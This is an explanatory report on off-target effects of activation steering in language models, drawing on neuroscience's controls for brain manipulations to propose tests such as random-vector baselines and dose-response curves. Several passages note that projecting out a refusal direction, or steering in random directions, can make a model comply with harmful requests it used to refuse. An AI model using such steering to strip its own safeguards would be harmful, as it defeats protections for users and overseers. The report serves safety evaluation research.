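# Off-target effects of activation steering and how to test for them

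## What activation steering does and what counts as a side effect

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes internally while it runs. It leaves the user's prompt and the model's weights, the parameters it acquired in training, unchanged. For instance, an engineer who wants a more concise model looks for a pattern in the internal numbers that goes with concise answers, and adds some of that pattern at each step as the model writes. The method takes little compute, and the engineer can adjust its strength. Steering also tends to change more than the engineer intended, and these unintended changes are its side effects, or off-target effects.

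### The steering operation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that keeps a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. This running list is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. Because every layer adds to the same list, a researcher can add to it too, and all later layers will then compute with the altered values.

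An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length 1. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write the operation as

h′ = h + α·n·v

where h is the activation the model would otherwise have had, v is the direction, n is the typical size of an activation at that layer, and α is the steering strength. They compute n as the average length of the last token's activation over a set of calibration prompts. This makes α a fraction: at α = 0.05 the push is 5% as long as a typical activation. They apply it to every token of the prompt and the reply, at a single layer near the middle of the model (layer 16 of 34 in Google's Gemma-3-4B).

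Suppose a toy model has three numbers per activation. Let h = (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, and let n = 5, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α = 0.1. The push is 0.1 × 5 × v = (0.3, 0.4, 0), so h′ = (3.3, 0.4, 4). The dot product with v measures how much of the direction an activation contains. It rises from 3 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.8 to 3.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.3, and this increase of 0.5 equals the length of the push. But the push also changes the second number from 0 to 0.4. If a later layer uses that number for an unrelated purpose, the push unintentionally disturbs that use too.

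The effect of a given α depends on the model and the direction. When Ong and colleagues steered various behaviors, the largest α that left the text intact ranged from 0.008 to 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.3 to 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the behavior.

The other common operation removes a direction. Projecting v out of an activation h subtracts the part of h that lies along v, giving h′ = h − (h·v)v. In the toy example, h contains 1.8 of v, so the result is (3, 0, 4) − (1.08, 1.44, 0) = (1.92, −1.44, 4), whose dot product with v is zero. Addition moves every activation by the same amount, whereas projection moves each one in proportion to how much of v it contains and leaves an activation with none of v unchanged. Complete projection also has no strength to set. It suits suppressing a behavior, such as refusal, while addition can push along the direction or, with a negative α, against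 it.

### Finding a direction

Most work computes the steering vector as a difference of means. Ong and colleagues write roughly 50 pairs of prompts for each behavior, with one prompt expressing the behavior and the other suppressing it. They record the activation at the last token of each prompt, subtract one from the other within each pair, average the differences and rescale the result to length 1. The vector includes anything that differs systematically between the two sets of prompts. For example, if the prompts that express conciseness are also blunter, the vector will include some bluntness.

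A steering vector can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell activations with the behavior from activations without it. The probe's weights form a vector that one can add like any other. One can also optimize a vector directly, using gradient descent to adjust it until the steered model assigns high probability to sample responses that show the behavior. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods, ranging from differences of means to auxiliary networks that produce an intervention from a written description of the goal. The 23 also include prompting and fine-tuning as baselines.

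Sparse autoencoders are trained without a target behavior. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed vector per active feature. Each of those vectors is a candidate for steering. *Steering LLMs?* treats the features as ["a set of linear probes without known labels"], so someone has to work out afterwards what each one represents.

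The labels that people or models attach to features can mislead. The May 2026 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions, and in each group only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Researchers also disagree about how well features steer. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) left features out of its tests because they had done worse than plain directions in earlier comparisons, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they can beat simple baselines.

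Single neurons provide steering directions without training. A neuron in a transformer's feedforward block adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that these vectors steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods do. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because one neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looks instead at the vector a neuron adds, and finds that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But a cleaner vector does not guarantee a mild effect. In Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, experimenters pushed each of the model's 442,368 neurons up and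 then down and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model identified itself as someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. The pushes were large, between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical activation size.

Most of these recipes rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction and its intensity as distance along that direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also built two vectors that steer toward separate tasks when used alone but toward an unrelated third task when added together. One possible objection is that these vectors are unnatural because they were optimized to behave this way, and that a difference of means would not do the same.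 Hewitt replies that nobody has precisely defined "natural" in this context. The results mean that a vector's name is a poor guide to everything the vector does, though some directions may still behave as the hypothesis predicts.

### Origins and present uses

By 2016, image researchers were shifting internal activations along a "smiling" direction. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Activation Addition* that a single pair of prompts could be enough to steer a language model. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to the model's activations as it continued "I hate you because". The model produced an insult without steering and a declaration of love with it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) set out a wider program in *Representation Engineering* for reading concepts such as truthfulness and morality from a model's activations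 and then controlling those concepts.

By 2026, steering was used for much more than changing sentiment. Goyal and Daumé III steer models to reduce over-refusal (declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one) and to make answers stick to a supplied document. Anthropic's *persona vectors* research (2025) identified patterns of activity that control character traits, and its *assistant axis* research (2026) ties a model's usual helpful-assistant manner to another such pattern. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of a small Qwen model by rewriting some of the small model's weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this edit also amounts to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activation.

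### Efficacy, specificity and off-target effects

Efficacy is how much steering changes the target behavior, and specificity is how well it leaves other behavior unchanged. An off-target effect is a change that steering causes in any other behavior, measured against the unsteered model on the same prompts. The term appears in Anthropic's October 2024 feature-steering study, where steering features that seemed to concern gender bias also shifted the model's age bias.

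Papers on activation steering use "target" in conflicting ways. Goyal and Daumé III call the behavior they steer the "target property", and the survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "target concept" in the same sense. Ong and colleagues call the steered behavior the "source" and use "target" for the behaviors they check for side effects, although their introduction reverses these terms. A large effect on the target is therefore a success in one paper and a side effect in another. In this report, the "intended behavior" is the one that steering is meant to change, and an "untargeted behavior" is any that it is meant to leave alone.

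Off-target effects are not always harmful. Yang and colleagues subtract the steered model's score from the unsteered model's, so a negative result means an accidental improvement. It is also not always clear whether a change is off-target. When Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B toward minimal answers, its score for giving examples fell by 0.92 on a four-point scale, but leaving out examples is arguably part of giving a minimal answer. Whether a change counts as off-target depends on what the person steering wanted, so it is best to write that down before looking at the results. However, overlapping definitions do not seem to explain most side effects. In Ong and colleagues' study, pairs of behaviors that almost exclude each other in unsteered text made up 12 to 17% of the significant effects, about the same as their share of all pairs.

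People often lump together three different kinds of damage. The crudest is broken text, where the model repeats itself or drifts into nonsense. Researchers commonly check for it with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a passage is under a language model. Turner and colleagues used the "Love" minus "Hate" vector to make continuations of posts from the forum /pol/ less toxic. The toxicity score fell only from 0.323 to 0.305, while perplexity rose from 19.3 to 48.0.

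A model can also lose ability while still writing fluently, so that it gets more facts or sums wrong. Standard benchmarks with known answers can detect this if they cover the affected ability. Turner and colleagues found a negligible effect on factual questions unrelated to the steering vector, but they had not examined reasoning. Anthropic's 2024 study described a "sweet spot" of steering strengths where a model keeps its abilities, which decline at higher strengths, sometimes until the model is unusable.

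The remaining kind of side effect is a coherent change in another behavior. The replies read well and the benchmark scores hold, but the model hedges less, volunteers more advice, or complies with requests it used to decline. This kind is the hardest to notice, partly because nothing in a single reply looks wrong. To see that steering made an answer more confident, someone has to compare it with what the unsteered model would have written. The change also appears only on prompts that call for the behavior. A request to book a flight can show whether a model asks clarifying questions, but a tester who uses only such requests will never see a change in whether it refuses dangerous ones.

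Common evaluations of steering have been poorly suited to catching such changes in a model's character. Goyal and Daumé III reviewed twelve earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight checked fluency or general performance, but only two checked behaviors closely related to the intended one, and one of those did so only partially. None tested whether those related behaviors held up under unusual or adversarial prompts.

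Efficacy and specificity call for different kinds of evidence. A single change in the intended behavior establishes that a steering vector is effective, but showing that it is specific means showing that it changed one disposition and nothing else. The list of other behaviors to check is open-ended, and failing to find a change in one of them may only mean that the test was too weak or that the prompts never gave the behavior a chance to appear. Side effects are common enough that researchers cannot assume they are absent. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they stimulate or silence part of a brain and want to attribute the result to that part alone.

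## How neuroscience shows that a manipulation is specific

Neuroscientists learn what a part of the brain does partly by interfering with it and watching what changes. But an animal can lose a skill when an experimenter silences an area with a drug, even if that area doesn't hold the skill. The drug may have leaked into neighboring tissue, the animal may have reacted to the procedure, or the silenced area may only have been keeping another area working. Neuroscientists have developed tests for these possibilities, and most have a counterpart in steering.

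### Tools for changing brain activity

The oldest tool is the lesion, the permanent destruction of tissue. A surgeon can remove it by suction or inject a toxin that overstimulates the neurons until they die. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, point out that suction often cuts nerve fibers that pass through the area, whereas a toxin can spare them. A deficit after suction may therefore come from a severed connection between two other areas.

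Silencing drugs wear off after a few hours. Muscimol, a common one, mimics GABA, a chemical that neurons use to inhibit one another. It takes 10 to 20 minutes to work fully, and the experimenter cannot easily check how far it has spread. Electrical microstimulation instead adds activity by passing a small current through a fine electrode to make nearby neurons fire.

Optogenetics makes chosen neurons respond to light. The experimenter gives them a gene for a light-sensitive protein, called an opsin, often by injecting a virus that carries the gene. Some opsins make a neuron fire when light reaches them and others silence it, so the experimenter can switch cells on or off within milliseconds.

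Different methods can produce opposite results for the same brain area. Bell and Bultitude cite work on the frontal eye fields, which help control eye movements. Patients with permanent damage there were worse at suppressing eye movements, but temporary disruption with magnetic pulses made people better at it.

### A shift in a predicted direction

Some of the clearest evidence for a specific effect comes from area MT, a region of monkey visual cortex. More than 90% of its neurons are each tuned to a particular direction of motion. Neurons tuned to the same direction sit together in columns, so a small current can excite a group tuned mostly to one direction, such as upward.

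*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes how Salzman and others in the group did this. A monkey watched a cloud of dots, some moving together and the rest jumping about at random, then reported the direction of motion by looking at one of two lights. On a randomly chosen half of the trials, the experimenters passed 10 microamps (µA) through the electrode while the dots were on the screen. On the other half, the same monkey judged the same dots without stimulation, as a comparison.

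The current biased the monkey's answers toward the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. The researchers expressed the size of this bias as the percentage of extra dots that would have had the same effect, which was 7.7% and 20.1% in two example experiments. Across three monkeys, the current had a significant effect at only 30 of 62 sites, but at 29 of those 30 the bias went in the predicted direction. If each bias had been equally likely to go either way, at least 29 of 30 would go in the predicted direction about once in 35 million tries.

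A distracting or painful current would have made the monkey less accurate, but there is no reason it would have biased the monkey toward the direction preferred by the neurons near the electrode. A habit of looking to one side cannot explain the result either, because the preferred direction, and the eye movement that reported it, varied from site to site. In one case the preferred direction reversed as the electrode advanced, and stimulating at two points only 250 µm (a quarter of a millimeter) apart biased the monkey in opposite directions. The effect also shrank or vanished when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered.

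The current arrived while the monkey was already looking at moving dots, so the artificial signal mixed with the brain's response to the dots. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (2015), a review of such experiments, suggests that this mixing may produce a more natural pattern of activity than stimulation alone. Steering is similar, since the vector is added to activations produced by a real prompt.

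### Dose

Murasugi, Salzman and Newsome (1993) varied the current in MT and found that 80 µA usually reduced or abolished the directional bias seen at 10 µA, and often lowered accuracy. Someone who had tested only 80 µA might have concluded that stimulating MT just confuses the monkey.

This is probably because a larger current reaches more tissue, including columns that prefer other directions. The effect stayed specific when the experimenters instead raised the pulse frequency to 500 per second. "Strength" therefore covers both how hard the manipulation drives the intended neurons and how many other neurons it reaches, and an experimenter can vary the two separately. A difference of about 100 µm in position could also determine whether the bias appeared.

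A dose can also be too low to affect behavior while still affecting the brain. In *Single pulse electrical stimulation in white matter modulates iEEG visual responses* (2026), experimenters stimulated patients with enough current to change recorded activity in visual cortex, but less than the amount that reliably changes behavior. The patients' visual responses grew stronger, but their accuracy did not change. Testing a single dose is therefore not very informative. A dose-response curve, which plots the size of an effect against the strength of the manipulation, shows where the effect begins and where it turns into general impairment.

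The effect of a manipulation need not grow steadily with its strength, or even keep the same sign. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, used light to excite inhibitory neurons across a wide patch of mouse cortex. Over much of the range of light intensities, turning up the light made these neurons less active. The surrounding excitatory neurons had fallen quiet, and the loss of their input outweighed the direct excitation from the light. The inhibitory neurons' activity began to rise only when the light was strong enough to silence most of the excitatory neurons.

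### Controls for the procedure

An optogenetic experiment affects an animal in several ways besides changing the activity of the chosen neurons. *Principles of designing interpretable optogenetic behavior experiments* (Allen, Singer and Boyden, 2015) lists many of them. Light warms brain tissue, sometimes by a fraction of a degree or more, and warmth can make neurons fire more. The animal may also see the light and react to it. The virus that delivers the gene for the light-sensitive protein, and the protein itself, can change the cells even in the dark.

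Neuroscientists' main control is a second group of animals treated identically except for the opsin. These animals receive a virus that carries only the gene for a harmless fluorescent protein, then get the same light in the same place. If their behavior changes too, something other than the opsin is responsible. Another control uses an opsin with a mutation that stops it from responding to light, which also accounts for the burden of making the opsin.

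A manipulation can also introduce something unintended. One strain of mice carries an opsin in the neurons that use acetylcholine, a signaling chemical. The DNA used to target the opsin to those neurons also contained a gene for a protein that transports acetylcholine. According to Allen and colleagues, these mice have altered acetylcholine signaling and behave differently as a result. Similarly, a steering vector for conciseness can also make a model's responses blunter.

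The light-only control can rule out light alone as the cause of an effect, but Bernard (2020) points out in *Optogenetics* that the effect may still require light as well as neural firing. If a behavior changes only when the chosen neurons fire and the tissue is slightly warm, light without the opsin will have no effect, and the experimenter will wrongly credit the neurons alone. Producing the same effect by different means can narrow this gap. For example, Allen and colleagues suggest repeating an experiment with opsins that have similar effects on voltage but move different ions, since those opsins are unlikely to share every side effect.

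A control also needs enough subjects to detect an effect of the size it is meant to rule out. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, shone light on the visual cortex of four mice without an opsin and found no change in how well they detected faint patterns (p = 0.86). Four mice are too few to reveal a small effect of light, but silencing the same area with an opsin caused a drastic impairment. The control makes it unlikely that light alone produced a deficit that large.

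### Spread through the network

Even when the procedure is harmless, the change in activity may spread beyond the target. Li and colleagues compared eight optogenetic ways of silencing small regions of mouse cortex. They found that the light spread 0.25 to 0.5 mm to the side, but neurons fell silent over 1 mm or more, in a brain only about 10 mm long.

Scattered light could not account for most of this spread. Orange light illuminated a volume 28 times as large as blue light did, yet the silencing spread about equally far with both. It also began about 10 milliseconds later at a distance of 2 mm. Both findings suggest that the effect spreads through the circuit, with neurons farther away going quiet because they lose input they depend on when neurons near the light stop firing.

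Silencing one area can disrupt a behavior that depends on a neighboring area, because the silencing spreads. Li and colleagues suggest silencing many points around the area of interest, mapping which ones disrupt the behavior, and using the known spread to work out which region is responsible. A more direct remedy is to limit which cells can respond to the light. When they injected a virus that put the opsin into a patch of cortex half a millimeter wide, they reduced the radius of the silenced region to about 0.5 mm.

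Neurons also fired above their normal rate for hundreds of milliseconds after the light went off. After four seconds of silencing, this rebound exceeded 30% of the normal rate even at low light power. A behavior measured just after silencing may therefore reflect too much activity rather than too little.

### Measuring what should stay the same

Controls show whether the manipulation caused a change. To learn whether the change was selective, an experimenter also has to measure abilities that the manipulation should not affect. For example, Newsome and colleagues injected a toxin into MT on one side of a monkey's brain, which processes the opposite half of the visual field. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction in that half.

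They also tested the monkey on the same dots in the other half of the visual field, and its performance there had not changed. A monkey that was tired, inattentive or not thirsty enough to work for juice would have done worse on both sides. Then they measured the faintest stationary stripes whose orientation the monkey could judge in the affected half. This threshold had not changed either, so the lesion had not damaged vision in general. A second monkey showed the same pattern.

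Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when brain damage impairs one ability and spares another. A dissociation alone could arise because the impaired task is harder, and so more sensitive to any damage. Bell and Bultitude explain that a double dissociation, in which damage to a different area impairs the second ability and spares the first, makes a stronger case. The equivalent for steering would be a second vector that changes the untargeted behavior but not the intended one.

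The MT experiment supports the claim that the lesion impaired the perception of motion but not contrast, and did so in one half of the visual field but not the other. The researchers measured only what they needed to test the most plausible alternative explanations, so the experiment does not show that the lesion left everything else intact. This approach is sensible for studying what MT does, but it would provide weak evidence that a treatment has no side effects.

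### Silencing one area can disable another

Even when a manipulation affects the chosen area exactly as the experimenter intended, behavior can change because of the effects that follow elsewhere in the brain. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, using two skills that animals can perform without the manipulated area.

For the first skill, rats learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier work had shown that rats keep this skill after surgeons remove their motor cortex. But when Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, their performance deteriorated badly. After larger injections, two of the rats made only a few single presses and earned no rewards. Yet the team estimated that the standard injection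 affected much less tissue than the surgeries had removed.

One rat performed badly even on the weakest solution of muscimol. But when the experimenters later destroyed its motor cortex, it performed as well ten days after surgery as it had without the drug. In another five rats, exciting motor cortex with a pulse of light also disrupted the sequence, even though the same pulse produced no visible movement in a resting rat.

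If motor cortex stored the skill, destroying it should have been at least as harmful as silencing part of it for a few hours. The lesioned rats are unlikely to have relearned the task with other parts of the brain, because they had no chance to practice between the surgery and the test, and their movements returned in the same idiosyncratic form. The better explanation is that the skill resides in circuits below the cortex, and a sudden change in input from the cortex disrupts them. Otchy and colleagues could not check this directly in rats, because nobody had mapped the circuits for the lever task.

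Zebra finches suit this check because each male sings one learned courtship song and researchers know the main brain areas involved. An area called HVC appears to generate the song's timing. Another area, Nif, sends excitatory signals to HVC, but finches without Nif sing normally. Otchy and colleagues confirmed this in five birds, which sang much as before when they resumed singing two days after surgery. The team then silenced Nif with muscimol in five other birds, whose songs broke down within about 20 minutes into variable, unstructured sounds, like the babbling of young finches or of adults that have lost HVC.

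That resemblance pointed to HVC, but the drug might simply have leaked there. To test this, the experimenters injected the same dose 300 to 500 µm above Nif, closer to HVC. If leakage were the cause, this should have done more harm, but it had no effect on the song. A third of the dose in Nif itself, however, damaged the song about as badly as the full dose. Injections of salt water had no effect.

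Finally, the team recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, activity in HVC dropped at once. When the birds began to sing again, after a little over an hour on average, some of their songs were badly degraded. The songs recovered by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC recovered by the third. Across birds, the disruption in HVC closely tracked how much of Nif was destroyed, which suggests that the loss of Nif caused the disruption, rather than the electric current used to destroy it.

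Otchy and colleagues attribute the recovery to homeostasis, the tendency of neurons to adjust their own excitability until their activity returns to its usual level. In a computer simulation of HVC as a chain of neurons, removing the input from Nif left many neurons just short of firing, so activity traveled slowly along the chain and often died out. Gradually making the simulated neurons more excitable restored the activity. The simulation predicted that birds would at first sing more slowly and break off early, and they did. Other mechanisms could produce the same pattern, as Otchy and colleagues acknowledge. The groups were small, and the experimenters generally knew which animals had received which treatment. Still, several independent checks support the finch result, and each would need a different flaw to explain it away.

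### Instructive and permissive roles

Otchy and colleagues use their results to distinguish two ways a behavior can depend on a brain area. An area is instructive if it supplies information or computation that the behavior needs, and permissive if it supplies neither but the behavior still fails when the area is suddenly silenced. Nif is permissive for an adult finch's song, but it would have looked instructive if they had only silenced it.

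The distinction applies to steering too. Suppose removing a direction makes a model stop refusing dangerous requests. The direction may have carried the model's assessment of danger. Alternatively, later layers may make that assessment from other information and do it badly when their input activations are unusual. It would be fair to call the direction "the danger direction" only in the first case.

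Quintana and colleagues devised a way to tell the two roles apart. They trained 13 mice to lick a spout when they saw a faint pattern, and put an opsin into the mice's primary visual cortex, V1. In the first stage they silenced V1 on a third of trials, and the mice were much worse at detecting the pattern on those trials. In the second stage they silenced V1 for whole sessions of about an hour. By the first full day of this stage, the mice had recovered most of their ability to detect the pattern. In the third stage they went back to silencing V1 on a third of trials.

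In the third stage, silencing V1 briefly brought the deficit back. If V1 were permissive, the circuits that do the detecting would have adjusted to its absence, and brief silencing should no longer have mattered. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is the mouse's default source of information for this task, and that the mouse switches to a backup only when V1 stays silent for long enough.

The mice did not start each day of continuous silencing badly and improve during the session, as they should have if the circuits had adjusted to the silencing but lost that adjustment whenever V1 came back on overnight. The light reduced firing in V1 by only about 76%, so the mice may have learned to use the remaining activity. However, seven other mice with V1 surgically removed also recovered much of their ability, which suggests that a backup exists outside V1.

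### Effects that fade

An effect can also disappear while the manipulation is still working. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (Fetsch, Odean and colleagues, 2018) returned to the moving-dots task, but used light to suppress small groups of MT neurons instead of exciting them. As expected, suppression biased the monkeys away from the direction those neurons prefer, by the equivalent of about 2% of the dots, on trials where the light cut the neurons' firing by more than 45%.

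Choosing the trials with the largest drops in firing could have produced the result by itself. Firing varies naturally from trial to trial, and a monkey is slightly less likely to choose a direction when the neurons tuned to it happen to be less active. To measure this effect, the researchers took trials without any light, labeled a random half of them as "laser" trials, and ran the same analysis. They repeated this 100 times with different labels. The average bias was several times smaller than the bias in the actual laser trials and was not statistically significant.

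The real bias faded over a long session. It was equivalent to 3.5% of the dots in the first 500 trials and 0.7% after that, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The neurons still responded to the light, which if anything suppressed them more in the later trials, by an average of 40% compared with 28% earlier. The bias also depended on the length of each trial. Early in a session, it was 4.7% when the dots appeared briefly and 0.6% when they stayed longer.

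Fetsch and colleagues speculate that other brain areas detected something wrong with the signals from MT and began to rely on other sources. The monkeys earned about 4% more rewards on trials with the light than without it, so they were not simply learning to avoid mistakes. The bias does not fade with every manipulation. When the group had earlier stimulated the same region electrically in one of these monkeys, the bias lasted throughout the session.

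A team that had tested only long trials, or only the end of each session, would have found no effect and might have concluded that MT plays no part in judging motion. Similarly, a test for side effects may show no change in an untargeted behavior only because something compensated under the test conditions.

### What carries over to steering

The table lists each standard, the mistake it is meant to prevent, and its nearest equivalent for a steered model. A control vector is one that the experimenter applies exactly like the steering vector but does not expect to produce the intended effect.

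| Standard in neuroscience | Error it rules out | Counterpart in steering |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which way the behavior will shift | Taking general disruption for a specific effect | State the expected change beforehand, and check that the opposite push reverses it |
| Mix in trials without the manipulation | Blaming the manipulation for differences between trials or days | Run the same prompts with steering off |
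| Deliver light without the opsin, or salt water without the drug | Crediting the target with an effect of the procedure | Apply a control vector of the same length at the same layer and tokens |
| Inject or stimulate at a neighboring site | Crediting the target with an effect of its neighbors | Steer at other layers and along similar directions |
| Test a range of doses | Taking an overdose, or too weak a dose, for the typical effect | Plot the intended and untargeted behaviors against steering strength |
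| Measure abilities that should not change | Calling a broad impairment selective | Score many untargeted behaviors, including closely related ones |
| Record from connected areas | Crediting the target with work done elsewhere | Trace how the push changes activations in later layers |
| Test early and late, on short and long trials | Missing an effect that something else has compensated for | Test short and long replies, and later turns of a conversation |

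In some ways a language model is a far better experimental subject than an animal. An engineer can give two copies of a model the same prompt and steer only one. If both copies also use the same random numbers to choose their words, the steering vector accounts for every difference between the replies. Researchers can't run this comparison on an animal, because it is never in exactly the same state for two trials. The engineer can also reset the model after each test, so nothing carries over to the next prompt.

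Steering also involves no heat, virus or surgery. Adding a vector of length zero leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so a literal copy of the light-only control would be useless. But adding any vector of a given length may disturb the model, whatever the vector's direction, so researchers need a control vector to measure that disturbance.

Engineers can also observe much more than neuroscientists can. Allen and colleagues write that an experimenter would ideally record a manipulation's effects in every cell of the nervous system, which was impossible when they wrote. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can save every activation, but they still have to work out which of the millions of changed values affect the model's behavior, and on which prompts.

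Other differences make steering harder to interpret. A neuron can fire only so fast, and some neurons stop firing if light stimulates them for too long, but nothing comparable limits the length of a steering vector. Optogenetics can also force a brain into unnatural states, for instance by making a whole population of neurons fire at once. With steering, though, just increasing the coefficient can put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. The model's behavior in that state may be weak evidence of the direction's role in ordinary use.

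"Neighboring" also means something different in a model, because all concepts share the same list of numbers in the residual stream. In the brain, the neurons of an MT column occupy their own piece of tissue, and the experimenters above could move a needle half a millimeter away from Nif. The closest equivalent in a model is to steer along a similar direction or at an adjacent layer, but either may still affect the original target.

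Models do not recover on their own, either. A finch's neurons adjust after it loses Nif, and this recovery revealed that the song did not depend on Nif. A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so the effect of permanently removing a direction does not fade over successive prompts. To imitate the lesion experiments, an engineer would have to train the model further with the direction removed and see which abilities came back. Even then, the training might teach the model a new way to do the task instead of uncovering the old one.

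The largest difference between these experiments and steering a language model is how much there is to check. Newsome's monkeys performed one or two tasks, and decades of anatomy and recordings had shown which alternatives were worth testing, so two well-chosen comparisons could make a persuasive case that the lesion was selective. People use a language model for thousands of purposes, and researchers have no comparable evidence about which of its behaviors are closely related to the one being steered.

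## Control conditions for a steering experiment

Suppose an engineer steers a model toward conciseness, and its replies become shorter but also hedge less. The conciseness direction may have caused both changes, but adding any vector of the same norm might also have reduced the hedging, as might an accidental feature of the prompts used to build the vector. Each control condition changes one part of the procedure and keeps the rest the same, so each can rule out a different explanation.

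### Controls without a vector

Running the unsteered model on the same prompts shows whether it would have behaved the same way without steering. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis et al., 2024) stresses this control because models have tendencies before steering. In its tests, Llama 2 7B Chat already favored truthful continuations over false ones, so a truthful answer from a steered copy would be weak evidence that steering worked.

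Comparing steered and unsteered outputs is more sensitive if it includes token probabilities as well as the generated text. Pres and colleagues steered a model toward myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. The generated answer was to wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. But at the word that decided the answer, the steered model gave "latter" and "immediate" a probability of 39% each. The unsteered model gave "latter" 31%, and "immediate" was not among its ten most likely words. With a different random seed, the steered model could easily have chosen the car now.

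A prompt that asks for the behavior serves as a positive control, a condition in which the effect ought to appear. If adding "please be concise" doesn't change the conciseness score, the test cannot detect the behavior, and a steering vector that fails it may still work. The prompt also helps interpret side effects. If it shortens replies and reduces hedging as much as the vector does, then losing some hedges is probably part of writing concisely. If only the vector reduces hedging, the vector has an effect beyond making replies concise.

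### Random vectors

Steering with a random vector of the same norm as the steering vector tests whether any push of that size would produce the effect. Optogenetics experiments use a similar control, in which researchers shine light on cells that lack the opsin. To make the random vector, researchers usually draw each component independently from a normal distribution and rescale the result.

A random direction is a lenient control because it barely overlaps with any direction that later layers respond to. The cosine between two vectors measures their alignment, from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, when d is 4,096. If a later layer detects hedging along one particular direction, a random push moves the activation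 along it by only about 1.6% of the push's length. The chance of a cosine beyond 0.1, positive or negative, is less than one in a billion.

Real activations also vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose eight directions account for most of the variation. A random vector's component along those eight is typically only about 4% of its length (the square root of 8/4,096). A difference of means is computed from real activations, so a much larger share of its length probably lies along them. It might therefore have a larger effect than every random vector just because the model is more sensitive to those directions, whatever concept it represents.

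A stricter control draws random vectors with the same spread as real activations. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses a version of this, drawing random mixtures of the eight directions along which activations vary most. If a steering vector beats these mixtures, its effect comes from more than pushing along those directions. Some mixtures may contain part of the intended concept, which makes them harder to beat.

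### How much random directions do

Researchers disagree about whether random directions affect behavior. Ong and colleagues tested one at 7.5 times their calibrated coefficient, and it changed a behavior's score by only about 0.007 points on their four-point scale. The typical side effect of their real vectors was roughly 30 times as large. However, *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that steering in a random direction can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

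Differences in steering strength may explain much of this. Korznikov and colleagues added vectors 0.75 to 2 times as long as an average activation. Ong and colleagues probably ran their check on Gemma-3-4B, where their most common coefficient was 0.02. If so, 7.5 times that coefficient is 0.15, which is between a fifth and a thirteenth of the strength Korznikov and colleagues used. The gap may be narrower in other models, since Ong and colleagues normally used much larger coefficients for Qwen2.5-7B.

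The two groups also used different measures, with Korznikov and colleagues classifying each answer as safe or unsafe and Ong and colleagues using an average score, which can hide rare lapses. If one reply in 100 drops from the top of a four-point refusal scale to the bottom, the average falls by only 0.03, and by less if it includes prompts where refusal never comes up. Increases on some prompts can also cancel decreases on others. Ong and colleagues' check was small too, covering six cells of their results table with one random seed. It is good evidence that their scoring does not produce large spurious effects, but weak evidence that steering in random directions is safe.

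*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shows that steering in a random direction can substantially change a model's output at high strength. The experiment steered OLMo toward and away from a type of story content labeled "social", at six strengths, and included one random direction as a control. Compared with no steering, the random direction reduced the rate of social content by 6.6 percentage points at the second-highest strength and by 7.8 points at the highest.

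The choice of baseline changes how large the steering effects appear. At the second-highest strength, steering toward social content raised the rate by about 17 points compared with the unsteered model, and steering away lowered it by about 24. Compared with steering in a random direction, the changes were 24 points up and 18 down. Some of the apparent suppression of social content may therefore have come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. An experimenter needs both comparisons, because the first gives the total change and the second suggests how much of it steering in any direction would cause.

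### Vectors built the same way

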